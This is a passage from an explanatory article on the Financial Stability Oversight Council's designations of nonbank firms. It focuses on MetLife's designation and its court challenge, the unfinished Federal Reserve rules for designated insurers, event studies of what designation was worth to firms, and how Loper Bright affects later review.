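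The vote was nine to one, according to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2014). Woodall dissented again, and Adam Hamm, who had succeeded Huff as the nonvoting insurance commissioner, stated his opposition. DeMarco's successor, Melvin Watt, voted with the majority. Benjamin Lawsky, the head of New York's financial regulator, had also objected in a letter, which appears with the two members' dissents in the U.S. Senate's *FSOC Accountability* (2016). MetLife sued, and in its court brief it stressed Woodall's complaint that the Council should have addressed risky activities instead. FSOC replied that state regulation did not fully address the risks of MetLife's distress.

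### Asset managers and other firms left alone

The Council never designated BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, or Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, though Berkshire had more equity than AIG. Treasury & Risk reported that some companies cited such differences as evidence that the process was inconsistent or political. The Council does not publish its reasons for not designating a company, so outsiders cannot compare Berkshire's case with Prudential's, but they can more easily follow its thinking about asset managers.

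In September 2013 the Office of Financial Research published *Asset Management and Financial Stability*. The study described how fund managers might crowd into the same investments, how investors might all demand their money at once and force funds to sell, and how borrowing could make the losses worse. Fund companies objected that it relied on weak data, lumped together very different funds and treated managers as if they owned the money they invested. The SEC, which regulates these companies, invited public comments on the study. By the end of 2014 the Council's work on the industry was already controversial, according to American Banker's *Under Fire, FSOC Faces Tough Year in 2015*.

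The most serious objection was that an asset manager mostly invests its clients' money, so the clients take the gains and losses. An insurer, by contrast, owes its customers what it promised even if its investments do badly. If an asset manager fails, another firm can usually take over the accounts. The Council had accepted this in AIG's case, where it expected that other managers could take over the company's asset management business. It would therefore have been hard to show that distress at BlackRock itself, rather than heavy withdrawals from its funds, could threaten the financial system. The activities standard suited the dangers in the study better, since they could arise even when every manager was financially sound.

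According to FSOC minutes, asset management was on the agenda on 31 July 2014, alongside the annual reviews of AIG and GE Capital. The Council told its staff to focus on products and activities across the industry. In December, at the meeting where it designated MetLife, it took up a public request for comments on those products and activities.

MetLife complained in American Banker's *FSOC Tags MetLife as Systemically Significant* that the Council had embraced an activities-based approach for asset managers but rejected it for life insurers. Woodall had already found a similar inconsistency in the Prudential case. Some insurance customers hold their money in separate accounts, where they bear the investment risk much as a fund's investors do, and he argued that a run on these accounts would look the same to market participants as a run on managed funds. The complaint is fair for accounts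 where customers bear the risk, but weaker for MetLife's funding agreements, securities lending, and guaranteed separate accounts, because MetLife itself owed that money.

### The payment and clearing utilities

The eight financial market utilities that the Council designated in July 2012 caused much less trouble. None of them sued. They fall into three groups according to their main federal supervisor:

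- **Federal Reserve:** The Clearing House Payments Company, which runs a system for large payments between banks, and CLS Bank, which settles currency trades
- **CFTC:** the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which clears futures and other derivatives, and ICE Clear Credit, which clears credit default swaps
- **SEC:** the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities and settles trades in them, and three clearing houses, the National Securities Clearing Corporation for shares, the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation for government and mortgage bonds, and the Options Clearing Corporation for options

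One likely reason is that the importance of clearing houses is easy to see. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and has to pay if one of them defaults. If it stopped working, trades would go unsettled that day, and its members could rarely move their business elsewhere in time. The Council did not have to predict how millions of customers would behave. For Prudential and MetLife, by contrast, it had decided that losing their services was not the main danger.

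Access to the Federal Reserve may also have made designation more welcome to the utilities. Title VIII lets the Federal Reserve offer a designated utility an account and, in unusual or exigent circumstances, a loan, while a designated insurer gets neither. But this access cannot explain all eight cases, because CLS Bank and the Depository Trust Company already had Federal Reserve accounts.

The most convincing explanation is that designation left the utilities' existing regulators in charge. The Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC each had a vote on the Council, and each kept its leading role afterwards. Having a regulator was not enough, since the insurers had dozens. State insurance regulators had no vote on the Council, and designation put a new federal supervisor above them.

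AIG and GE Capital fit this explanation too. The Federal Reserve had supervised AIG as a whole since July 2011 because the group owned a savings bank, and it supervised GE Capital for the same reason. Designation brought them stricter standards but no new supervisor, and neither fought it. By contrast, Prudential had no regulator for the whole group when the Council designated it, and MetLife was no longer a bank holding company. Four companies are too few to confirm the explanation, and AIG's rescue gave it another reason not to fight. The U.S. Treasury also reviewed the process for designating the utilities in November 2017, along with the process for nonbank companies.

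## What designation required of a firm and how firms responded

Designation imposed some duties on a company immediately. The rest depended on standards the Federal Reserve still had to write, and it apparently never finished the ones for insurers.

### Duties from the first day

Once the Council designated a company, the Federal Reserve could examine its operations and risk management and take enforcement action against it. The company had to write a resolution plan, or "living will", explaining how it could go through bankruptcy without disrupting the financial system. It needed approval for certain acquisitions and generally could not merge with another company if the combined firm's liabilities would exceed 10 percent of all financial companies' liabilities. GE Capital had all these duties before the Federal Reserve set any standards specific to it, according to the Federal Reserve's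 order in the Federal Register. Designated companies also had to pay the assessments that fund the Council's staff.

### What section 165 requires

Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the Federal Reserve to set "enhanced prudential standards" for designated companies. Some of these standards are mandatory, and the table shows how far the Federal Reserve got with each.

| Mandatory standard | GE Capital | Designated insurers |
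|---|---|---|
| Resolution plan | In force before the 2015 order | In force under a general rule |
| Capital | Basic bank ratios from January 2016, stricter rules due in 2018 | Ideas published for comment in June 2016 |
| Liquidity | 30-day ratio from January 2016, further rules due in 2018 | Proposed in June 2016 |
| Risk management | Due in 2018 | Proposed in June 2016 |
| Stress tests | Due in 2018 | Liquidity tests proposed in June 2016 |
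| Limits on exposure to any one counterparty | Not in the order | Not in the proposal |

The Federal Reserve must cap a company's debt relative to its equity only if the Council also finds that the company poses a grave threat to financial stability, and the Council made no such finding for GE Capital. The Federal Reserve may add other requirements, such as a limit on short-term debt, more public disclosure, or contingent capital (typically debt that turns into equity when a company is in trouble). It must allow for the differences between nonbank companies and bank holding companies, and it may tailor the standards to individual companies.

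### GE Capital's order

The Federal Reserve proposed standards for GE Capital in November 2014, 16 months after its designation, and adopted them in July 2015. By then General Electric had announced that it would sell most of the business and ask for the designation to be lifted. *Opening Statement by Governor Daniel K. Tarullo* explains that the Federal Reserve was legally obligated to set the standards anyway.

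The Federal Reserve found that GE Capital's loans, funding and risks closely resembled those of a large bank holding company, so it based the company's requirements largely on the bank rules. From January 2016, GE Capital needed common equity worth at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. It needed a further buffer of 2.5 percent to avoid restrictions on dividends and some bonuses.

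The liquidity rule required GE Capital to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to cover its expected net payments over 30 days of stress. If it expected to pay out $30 billion more than it received in that period, it would need $27 billion of these assets in 2016, when the requirement was 90 percent, and $30 billion from 2017. GE Capital kept much of its cash in other banks and asked for those deposits to count for more toward the requirement. The Federal Reserve refused because many banks might run short of cash at the same time, and because the change would tie GE Capital more closely to the banks.

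The second phase would have added stress tests, capital planning, fuller risk management and limits on dealings between GE Capital and its parent. It would have applied only if the company was still designated on 1 January 2018, according to the Federal Reserve (2015). The Council ended GE Capital's designation in June 2016, so only the first phase took effect, and it lasted about six months.

### The unfinished insurer rules

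The Federal Reserve took longer to act on the insurers. It published its first proposals on 3 June 2016, almost three years after the Council designated AIG and Prudential and more than two months after MetLife won its case. Dechert's *US Federal Reserve Board Begins the Process of Regulating Insurance Companies* (2016) noted that this was nearly six years after the Dodd-Frank Act.

On capital, the Federal Reserve only asked for comments on possible frameworks, the step before proposing a rule. Its preferred "consolidated approach" for designated insurers would have sorted the whole group's assets and insurance liabilities into risk categories, applied a factor to each category, and set a minimum capital ratio for the group (Federal Reserve (2016)). This would have covered subsidiaries that state insurance regulators did not supervise, such as the one that sold AIG's credit default swaps.

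The other document, the Federal Reserve's *Notice of proposed rulemaking to apply enhanced prudential standards* (2016), was a full proposal on governance, risk management and liquidity. Each designated insurer would have needed a chief risk officer and a chief actuary. It would also have had to project its cash flows, test them under stress, and keep a plan for raising money if its usual sources became unavailable. These requirements addressed the danger the Council had described, that a rush of withdrawals would force an insurer to sell its bonds.

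Claims Journal (2016) reported that Federal Reserve officials gave no date for finishing either set of rules. They do not appear to have finished them before the Council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no designated insurers to regulate. The Federal Reserve (2023) completed a capital rule for insurers in October 2023, using a different method that adds up the requirements of a group's separate companies. Under the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules*, it applies to insurance groups that own a bank or savings institution, not to companies designated by the Council.

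Hulse (2024), in *Statement of Bill Hulse*, argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that designating a company without telling it which standards will follow denies it due process. He wanted the Federal Reserve to give the Council the likely requirements and their estimated costs before any vote on designation. The Federal Reserve's delay in setting standards for insurers was partly excusable, because bank rules suit insurers badly and the Act expects it to take account of such differences. But it could have published an outline of those standards before the Council designated any insurers. Without one, the Council could not have made a good estimate of what designation would cost MetLife, and a court later faulted the Council for lacking such an estimate.

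### Designation as a threat

*Regulation by Threat* defends designation largely on the ground that even unfinished rules can change what companies do. Daniel Schwarcz and David Zaring, law professors who also filed briefs in the MetLife case as outside experts, argue that nobody can reliably tell which nonbank companies endanger the financial system. The Council's 2012 guidance offered seven possible measures of interconnectedness and four of leverage, and there is no agreed way to weigh one factor against another. They cite a Congressional Research Service review that found the Council's analyses of individual companies generally plausible but could not confirm that the Council was more likely to designate companies that posed a greater threat.

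Schwarcz and Zaring don't consider this a fatal weakness. They think designation is mainly meant to keep companies well away from the kind of business that ruined AIG and Lehman Brothers, and that it can do this if it is costly and the test is flexible. Companies that don't know the exact threshold have to leave a margin of safety, because they can't take risks right up to it or restructure their deals to stay technically below it.

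Some argue that designation also puts pressure on a company's existing regulator. No agency wants the Federal Reserve to take over some of its authority and second-guess its decisions, so the existing regulator has a reason to address dangerous practices first. As evidence, they cite new SEC rules for money market funds and reforms of state insurance regulation.

Because companies have to guess what the Council objects to, they may give up harmless business. AIG's managers, for example, doubted that breaking up the company would end its designation. Schwarcz and Zaring accept this as an unavoidable drawback that mainly affects borderline companies. But under their theory the harm is hard to limit, because the threat of designation works only if designation is expensive, and the more expensive it is, the more a mistaken designation hurts.

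The evidence comes mostly from companies that the Council had already designated. GE Capital sold much of its business, MetLife decided to separate part of its business, and AIG cut its workforce to half of its 2008 peak. AIG is a weak example because the comparison starts five years before its designation. *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks* (Labonte and Webel, 2018) reports that AIG's assets fell from $1,048 billion in 2007 to $498 billion in 2016, but that the large majority of its restructuring came before designation. The Council removed Prudential's designation even though the company had grown while designated.

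The remaining two companies, GE Capital and MetLife, show only how companies try to escape designation, whereas the theory is mainly about companies that avoid danger so that the Council never designates them. There is little evidence about such companies. Schwarcz and Zaring mention that several insurers sold their banks, at least partly to escape federal supervision. This suggests that insurers disliked being supervised by the Federal Reserve, but it does not show that they gave up risky products to avoid designation.

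### MetLife's separation of its retail business

In January 2016, while its lawsuit was pending, MetLife announced that it would separate much of its US retail business, which sold life insurance and variable annuities. A variable annuity is a retirement product whose value depends on investments, often with a guaranteed minimum. Fox Business' *MetLife Shares Surge On Plan To Separate U.S. Retail Business* put the new company's assets at around $240 billion and its share of MetLife's operating earnings at about 20 percent.

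MetLife's chief executive, Steven Kandarian, said the risk of higher capital requirements had contributed to the decision, according to Retirement Income Journal. The Federal Reserve would not publish its ideas for those requirements until June. MetLife had also been buying back fewer shares while it waited for the rules. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) quoted an analyst's estimate that escaping designation might free $2.5 billion or more for shareholders. Because MetLife was reacting to rules that did not exist, this is fairly good evidence for the threat theory.

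But MetLife also had reasons besides designation to leave this business. Fortune (2016) reported that the retail unit's operating income had fallen 33 percent in the third quarter of 2015 and 19 percent in the fourth. Roberts (2016), in *MetLife Cites Variable Annuities As Factor In Separation Plan*, named the annuities as a consideration. Interest rates had also been very low since the financial crisis, which makes long-term guarantees more expensive for insurers.

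Investors liked the plan, and MetLife's shares rose 8 percent in after-hours trading, according to an earlier Fortune report (2016). But investor pressure is hard to separate completely from the effect of designation, because some investors wanted break-ups partly to end designation. Carl Icahn and John Paulson had already urged AIG to become smaller and simpler for this reason, and an analyst told Insurance Journal (2016) that MetLife's announcement would probably intensify such calls.

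MetLife went ahead with the separation after winning in court in March 2016, which suggests that designation was not its only reason. This is only partial evidence, because the government appealed and the designation could have returned. Kandarian said that designation had been a significant factor but that the reasons for separating had not changed, according to Wink's *MetLife CEO*. In MetLife's *New Name Embodies Promise to Consumers* (2016), published in July, he stressed focus and flexibility. MetLife completed the separation in August 2017, moving about $220 billion in assets to a new company, Brighthouse Financial. Designation probably strengthened the case for leaving a business that was already doing badly.

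It is less clear that the separation made the financial system safer. MetLife became smaller, and trouble in its old retail business would no longer bring down the whole group. But that business's promises to customers moved to another insurer, and if the two companies hold similar bonds, a crisis could force both to sell at the same time.

### A promise of rescue or a burden

Other critics worry that designation is too generous to the companies it covers. A Mercatus Center publication argues that the Council's power to designate companies entrenches the too-big-to-fail problem. If investors take the label as a promise of rescue, they have less reason to watch what the company does with their money. The company can then take larger risks while taxpayers bear part of the possible loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. A competitor of GE sued over the advantage it thought designation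 gave GE, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the competitor lacked standing.

Researchers have tried to settle the question with event studies. They estimate how a company's share price would have moved without a piece of news, usually based on how the overall market moved. They then treat the difference between the actual and estimated movement, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the news.

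The best evidence that designation implied a promise of rescue comes from the Financial Stability Board's international list of July 2013, which named nine insurers from six countries, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What’s the Value of a TBTF Guaranty* (2015)). Dewenter and Riddick's *What's the value of a TBTF guaranty* (2023) found that the listed insurers had average abnormal returns of 14 percent and that their average probability of default fell by 15.6 percent. Other large insurers saw no significant change in returns, but their probability of default rose by 27 percent. Dewenter and Riddick conclude that investors expected the protection to be worth more than the new rules would cost. They found only a marginal increase in the expected riskiness of the listed companies' assets, so the study gives little support to concerns about moral hazard.

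Zanghieri (2017), in *The value and price of a "too-big-to-fail" guarantee*, followed the international rules over a longer period and found that the gains did not last. Investors worked out which insurers would be on the list well before it was published, and their first reaction was positive. When regulators disclosed how they would calculate the extra capital, the same insurers had sizeable negative abnormal returns.

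*On Becoming an O-SII*, an event study of banks that the European Banking Authority listed as systemically important, found that their shares fell at first but that investors changed their view within days, apparently because they came to expect a rescue. According to Insurance Portal, the rating agency Standard & Poor's reported about a year after the international list of systemically important insurers came out that the label had had no direct effect on insurers' credit ratings.

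The insurance studies are imperfect evidence about the effects of US designation. The Financial Stability Board does not supervise companies, and the nine insurers came from countries that might treat a failing company very differently. The Council also designated AIG ten days before the international list appeared and was already considering Prudential, so the share prices of the US companies may reflect the Council's actions as well as the list.

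In *The Value of Systemic Unimportance*, Naubert and Tesar (2019) found significant positive abnormal returns on the day MetLife won in court, for both MetLife and AIG, which was still designated. They estimated that the ruling was worth $1.4 billion to MetLife, which had claimed $8 billion in its complaint, and that the company would be 3.4 percent more profitable without designation.

The cost could be higher than $1.4 billion, because investors had already given MetLife some chance of winning and knew that the government might appeal. The law firm Perkins Coie illustrated this with the unadjusted rise in MetLife's shares, which was 5 percent, or $2.3 billion. If the ruling cut the chance that the designation would survive from 75 to 25 percent, investors must have expected designation to cost twice that amount, or $4.6 billion. On the same assumption, Naubert and Tesar's estimate of $1.4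 billion implies a cost of $2.8 billion. Their estimate would imply MetLife's figure of $8 billion only if the ruling had cut that chance by 17.5 percentage points.

This is evidence from one company on one day, but it is more direct than anything from the international list, and it suggests that designation was a burden. It does not rule out an implicit guarantee, since share prices reflect only the net effect. MetLife's shareholders may have placed some value on the prospect of a rescue and still expected the capital rules to cost them more.

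## The MetLife court case

MetLife sued the Council in Washington in January 2015, a month after the Council designated it. Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation on 30 March 2016 (*MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, 2016). She found that the Council had departed from its 2012 guidance in two ways without admitting it, and that it had wrongly refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She did not decide whether MetLife's distress could threaten the financial system. No other company has challenged its designation in court, so this is the only ruling on how the Council must justify a designation.

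### The claim that MetLife was not eligible

MetLife's most ambitious argument was that the Council had no power to designate it. A company is eligible only if financial activities account for at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets. The Dodd-Frank Act defines "financial" using a list from an older banking law, and the entry for insurance covers insuring people "in any State". MetLife read this as excluding insurance sold abroad. More than 30 percent of its assets and more than 25 percent of its revenue were foreign, so on that reading it fell below 85 percent on both measures.

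The Council called the argument disingenuous. In 2000, MetLife had sought to register with the Federal Reserve as a financial holding company and had certified that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were engaged in financial activities. The subsidiaries it listed included a life insurer in Uruguay and a reinsurer in Canada. Ten years later, the Federal Reserve let MetLife buy American Life Insurance Company from AIG and treated all of American Life's activities as financial, although only 2 percent of American Life's revenue came from the United States.

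Collyer sided with the Council. The list also covers investments that insurers hold, and MetLife's foreign subsidiaries qualified under that entry, so she did not need to decide what "in any State" means. MetLife had abandoned its original argument about this entry, and she held that it had lost the right to make its new ones because it had never raised them with the Council. She also thought the foreign subsidiaries clearly met the assets test, which only requires assets to be "related to" financial activities.

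### Vulnerability

The Council's 2012 guidance used three of its six categories to assess the harm a company's distress would cause, and the other three (leverage, liquidity risk and regulatory scrutiny) to assess "the vulnerability of a nonbank financial company to financial distress". But when the Council designated MetLife, it used all six to assess harm and assumed that the company was in distress. It added that neither the Act nor the guidance required it to consider how likely distress was.

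Under a 2009 Supreme Court decision, FCC v. Fox Television Stations, an agency may change its position if it shows that it knows it is doing so and gives good reasons. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The Council might have met this test with a page of explanation. Instead, its lawyer told Collyer at a hearing in February 2016 that its position had not changed.

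The lawyer also argued, as a fallback, that the Council had explained any change by writing that MetLife's approach would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. Collyer replied that this argument came too late and that the quoted phrase was from a passage about the statute, not the guidance. She called the Council's distinction between vulnerability and likelihood "facile" because the guidance itself described weak companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable".

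The Financial Stability Oversight Council made a better case on appeal. Its *Brief for Appellant* (2016) argued that the three disputed categories are relevant to both questions. High leverage, for example, makes a company more likely to fail and also forces a failing company to sell more assets. The Council had examined MetLife under all three categories. It found that customers could surrender for cash more than half of the $275 billion in liabilities in MetLife's general account, including $50 billion with little or no penalty, and that MetLife's total leverage was higher than that of all but one of its peers. It had not used these findings to estimate how likely MetLife was to fail, and it denied ever having promised to do so.

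The Council also relied on the wording of the Act. The test is whether a company's distress "could" pose a threat, and the section on the Council's duties refers to risks that companies may pose "in the event of" their distress or failure. Both phrases suggest that Congress wanted the Council to assume distress and ask what would follow. In *Brief of Professors*, the economists Acharya, Engle and colleagues (2016) supported the Council, arguing that an estimate of the likelihood of distress might be useful but was impossible to make.

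About two dozen law professors, led by Michael Barr, Gillian Metzger and Robert Jackson, also sided with the Council, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. They argued that the Council's reading of its own guidance was reasonable and that Collyer should have deferred to it. They warned that her reading would require the Council to ignore how the same facts bear on both a company's vulnerability and the effects of its distress.

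MetLife (2016) answered that if all six categories measured harm, the Council had no reason to divide them into two groups. The Council had also told state insurance regulators, when requesting information about MetLife, that it would assess vulnerability. On appeal, the Council pointed out that it had not estimated the likelihood of distress in its three earlier designations either. But it had not acknowledged a change of policy in those cases, and it had refused to show MetLife the full decisions.

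Another group of law professors, who supported MetLife, argued that any risk assessment has to consider both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, considers both for power plants. The professors added that if vulnerability has nothing to do with probability, the country is vulnerable to a zombie invasion.

MetLife had the better argument about the guidance. In ordinary English, a company is vulnerable to distress if it is likely to get into distress, and the Council's own explanation of the categories fits that meaning. The Council's argument about the Act was stronger, but Collyer did not have to decide whether the Act requires an assessment of vulnerability. She held only that the Council could not abandon its published approach without saying so.

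### Exposures and losses

Under the guidance, a company's distress counted as a threat only if the damage to financial markets was "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". For the exposure channel, the company's creditors and trading partners had to lose enough to "materially impair" them.

Collyer found that the Council had mostly added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife and assumed that the total was dangerous. For example, it wrote that the holders of $30.6 billion in securities backed by MetLife's funding agreements "could sustain losses". But it did not estimate how much they would lose, identify which institutions would then have to cut back, or show how those cutbacks would destabilize markets. Courts usually defer to an agency's predictions, but Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".

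MetLife wanted the Council to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from its exposure figures. If a bank has lent MetLife $100 million and holds as security $100 million of bonds that MetLife owns, the bank can sell the bonds and recover its money if MetLife defaults. The Council refused to subtract the collateral because creditors who all sold at once could push down prices and hurt other holders of the same assets. Collyer replied that this was a reason to worry about asset sales, not exposure, and that the Council had not measured the effect through either channel.

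She added that the Council's reasoning would have suited the activities standard, under which a company's interconnectedness alone can justify designation. The Council had relied only on the distress standard, which in her view required it to show how MetLife's distress would cause the damage.

On appeal, the Council accused Judge Collyer of demanding a forecast of the next crisis. It argued that past recovery rates were a poor guide because the largest US insurers ever to fail had less than $15 billion in assets and fewer than 500,000 policyholders, while MetLife had $816 billion in assets and 90 million policyholders in June 2013. The Council had estimated capital markets exposure to MetLife at $183 billion, but it argued that even MetLife's estimate of $90 billion was large enough to be dangerous. It also quoted Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke's 2009 testimony that the direct effects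 of a default by AIG understated the danger to the financial system. The law professors who supported the Council agreed that no regulator could achieve the precision Collyer wanted.

MetLife replied that Collyer had asked only for meaningful analysis. According to its evidence, none of the banks and insurers that regulators had listed as globally important would lose more than 2 percent of its equity if MetLife became insolvent. The largest exposure of any of these banks, after collateral and likely recoveries, was $3.2 billion. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had recently agreed to mortgage settlements of $13 billion and $16.65 billion without getting into distress. MetLife also pointed out that the Council's appeal brief described the $90 billion as losses MetLife had acknowledged. The figure was for exposures, and Collyer had already criticized the Council for confusing the two.

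These comparisons are good evidence that MetLife's failure would not by itself bring down a big bank, but weaker evidence about contagion, because frightened investors may also withdraw money from firms that have lost nothing. The Council's most specific contagion argument was that dozens of money market funds could fall below their fixed price of one dollar a share. But four months before the designation, the SEC had adopted rules that let funds restrict withdrawals in a crisis and ended the fixed price for funds that serve institutions. MetLife complained that the Council had assumed these reforms would have no effect.

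The Council had a better answer on asset sales, because it had modelled them. MetLife had submitted a study by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, which found that MetLife could meet even extreme demands for cash without seriously disrupting markets. The study assumed MetLife would sell its most liquid assets first. The Council ran a simulation in which MetLife sold assets in random order, and concluded that a fire sale could disrupt important markets.

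Neither assumption is quite right. A company in trouble would normally start by selling its most liquid assets, but the Council noted that MetLife could not freely sell all of its Treasury bonds, because it had lent some out and relied on them to meet capital requirements. Collyer's opinion does not discuss the simulation, so her criticism is less convincing on asset sales than on exposures.

### The cost of designation

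MetLife had told the Council that designation would cost it billions of dollars. Its chief executive also disclosed at the private hearing that the company had hired a firm to study a possible break-up if it was designated. The Council replied that the Act did not require it to weigh costs and benefits.

While MetLife's case was pending, the Supreme Court decided Michigan v. EPA (2015). The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA made that finding without considering cost, although it estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year. The Court held that this was unreasonable. It reasoned that "appropriate" is a broad word that normally covers all the relevant considerations, and that a regulation is not appropriate if it does much more harm than good.

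Collyer found that section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, like the statute in the Michigan decision, uses the word "appropriate". The section lists ten specific considerations, then requires the Council to take into account "any other risk-related factors that the Council deems appropriate". MetLife could therefore rely on the Michigan decision only if cost was a risk-related factor.

She drew on the Council's guidance to reach that conclusion. It said that some of the statutory factors measure a company's vulnerability to distress, so she reasoned that "risk" must include the risk that the company itself gets into trouble. MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more likely to fail, and the Council had never responded. Because the Council had refused to consider cost at all, nobody could know whether designation would do more harm than good.

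The Council also argued that it could wait to consider cost until the Federal Reserve had written its rules for insurers. Collyer rejected this argument because a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. The Council had said then that it did not have to consider cost, and had not said that it would do so later.

The Council's appeal was strongest on this issue. None of the ten considerations in section 113 mentions cost, although Congress expressly required regulators to consider it elsewhere in the same Act. The phrase "the Council deems appropriate" also lets the Council, rather than a judge, choose additional factors. The Council compared this phrase to a law that let the director of the Central Intelligence Agency dismiss employees whenever the director "shall deem" it advisable, wording the Supreme Court had read in 1988 as extremely deferential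 to the director.

The law professors who supported the Council also argued that estimating the cost of designation was impractical. The Council would have to predict rules that did not yet exist, how MetLife would restructure in response, and how investors would react to both. If it had to do this first, they argued, it might never designate any company. They added that Congress had already decided that dangerous companies should face stricter supervision despite the expense.

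MetLife said it wanted the Council to consider whether designation would defeat its own purpose by weakening the company, not to conduct a formal cost-benefit analysis. It argued that the general law on agency decisions required the Council to consider this, even if cost were not a risk-related factor. The Michigan decision also helped MetLife in another way, because the Clean Air Act also mentions cost in some places and not in others, and the Supreme Court had not taken this to mean that the EPA could ignore cost.

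The Council was probably right that Congress did not make cost a condition of designation. Collyer's argument that "risk-related" includes cost is strained, and higher capital requirements usually make a company safer, even if its shareholders earn less. But MetLife had made a specific claim about risk, and the Council should have answered it. A ruling based only on the Council's failure to answer that claim would have been easier to defend.

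The decision on cost attracted the most attention outside the insurance industry. The law firm Dechert represented the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported MetLife, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. In *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, Dechert told clients that the opinion raised significant issues for other financial regulators and for future designations.

### Arguments the judge did not reach

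Collyer had sufficient grounds to rescind the designation, so she did not decide MetLife's other arguments. One was that the Council had assumed far worse distress than its own definition of distress required, which was "imminent danger of insolvency or default". Parts of the Council's analysis assumed that all of MetLife's insurance subsidiaries failed at once, and one scenario left them about $63 billion short. MetLife also argued that the Council should have considered regulating risky activities across the insurance industry instead. The Council had refused to consider this because, it said, the statute did not list it as a consideration, the same reason it gave for not considering cost.

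MetLife's complaint about procedure was more fundamental. The same officials and staff had written the rules, investigated the company, heard its objections and made the final decision, and they had not let MetLife see the full record. Even after MetLife sued, the Council withheld or redacted nearly 2,000 pages. It agreed to release some of them, but MetLife needed a court order to get about 500. A company the Council designates in future could raise any of these arguments again.

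### What new guidance could fix

The ruling on vulnerability depended on the Council's own guidance. If the Council had announced in advance that it would assume distress, and explained why, Collyer would have had no broken commitment to enforce and would have had to decide whether the Act itself requires an assessment of vulnerability, as MetLife maintained. The timing of such an announcement matters because MetLife had relied on the old guidance in its submissions for years, and an agency must explain a change more fully when it upsets that kind of reliance.

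New guidance could only partly fix the problem with exposures. The Council could lower the level of damage that counts as a threat, or state that it will use total exposures without subtracting collateral. But every agency has to connect its evidence to its conclusion, so a judge could still object if the Council listed a company's debts and then asserted that the economy would suffer without showing how.

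Cost is different because the ruling on it rested on the Act and the Michigan decision. The Council can choose to consider cost, but it cannot use guidance to excuse itself from a duty that Congress imposed. Collyer did rely on the guidance for one step in her reasoning, that "risk" includes a company's own vulnerability. Without that passage, her conclusion that cost is risk-related would be harder to reach. The Council later added much of what she had demanded to its guidance, then removed it.

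### The appeal

Insurance Journal reported that Collyer at first released only a two-page order. The full opinion became public on 7 April 2016, and the government appealed the next day. The government filed its main brief in June, and MetLife replied in August.

Prominent supporters of both sides filed friend-of-the-court briefs (arguments from people who are not parties to a case). Two former chairmen of the Federal Reserve supported the Council in *Brief Amicus Curiae of Ben S. Bernanke and Paul A. Volcker* (2016). The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Brief Amici Curiae of Current and Former Members of Congress* and the *Brief of Amici Curiae Scholars of Insurance and Financial Regulation* (2016) also supported it. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (2016), which represents state regulators, supported MetLife, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed jointly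 with the fund industry's trade association. This division matched the split on the Council, where the members with insurance expertise had opposed the designation.

Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 24 October 2016. Two weeks later Donald Trump won the presidential election, and in April 2017 he ordered the Treasury to review how the Council designates companies. MetLife asked the court to put the appeal on hold during the review. In November, the Treasury recommended that the Council consider both the likelihood of a company's distress and the costs of designating it. The Treasury Secretary, who chairs the Council, now agreed with much of what Collyer had required.

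In January 2018 the Council and MetLife jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal, and it did. The only appellate decision in the case, from August 2017, was about a request by the advocacy group Better Markets to unseal court papers.

Collyer's ruling therefore ended MetLife's designation for good, but it does not bind any other judge. Another judge might accept her reasoning on the guidance but reject it on cost. Companies can still cite the opinion, and the Council would take a risk by ignoring it, because any designated company may sue in the same Washington court.

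### What Loper Bright changes

The Council argued in its appeal, as a fallback, that its interpretation of the Act on cost was at least reasonable. That could be enough under Chevron deference, a doctrine named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. It required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had argued in the trial court that the Council did not deserve this deference even if section 113 was ambiguous.

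The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in June 2024, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the law was new, but they do not have to accept it.

The change matters most for the question that Collyer left open, whether the Act requires an assessment of vulnerability. Under the old doctrine, a court could have upheld one Council's reading that the Act requires it and the next Council's reading that it does not. Now a court would choose the better reading, and an appeals court's answer would bind later Councils in that court, whatever they put in their guidance. The Council would still have good arguments from the words "could" and "in the event of", but it could no longer win just by showing that its reading was reasonable.

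Loper Bright's effect on the cost question is less clear. In that case, the Supreme Court recognized that Congress sometimes deliberately leaves a choice to an agency, and it gave the word "appropriate" as an example, citing Michigan v. EPA. A judge would therefore probably decide independently whether the cost of designation can be a "risk-related" factor. If it can, the judge would ask whether the Council had a reasonable basis for leaving it out. The words "the Council deems" would still help the Council at that point.

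Loper Bright does not give judges the same freedom over facts and predictions. A court should still defer to the Council's reasoned judgment about whether policyholders would run or whether a sale of bonds would disrupt a market. The decision also would not have excused the Council's unexplained changes of position. The Council had also asked for deference to its reading of its own guidance, which falls under a separate doctrine that the Supreme Court narrowed in Kisor v. Wilkie in 2019. A court would now be even less likely to accept a reading that an agency had adopted only for a lawsuit.

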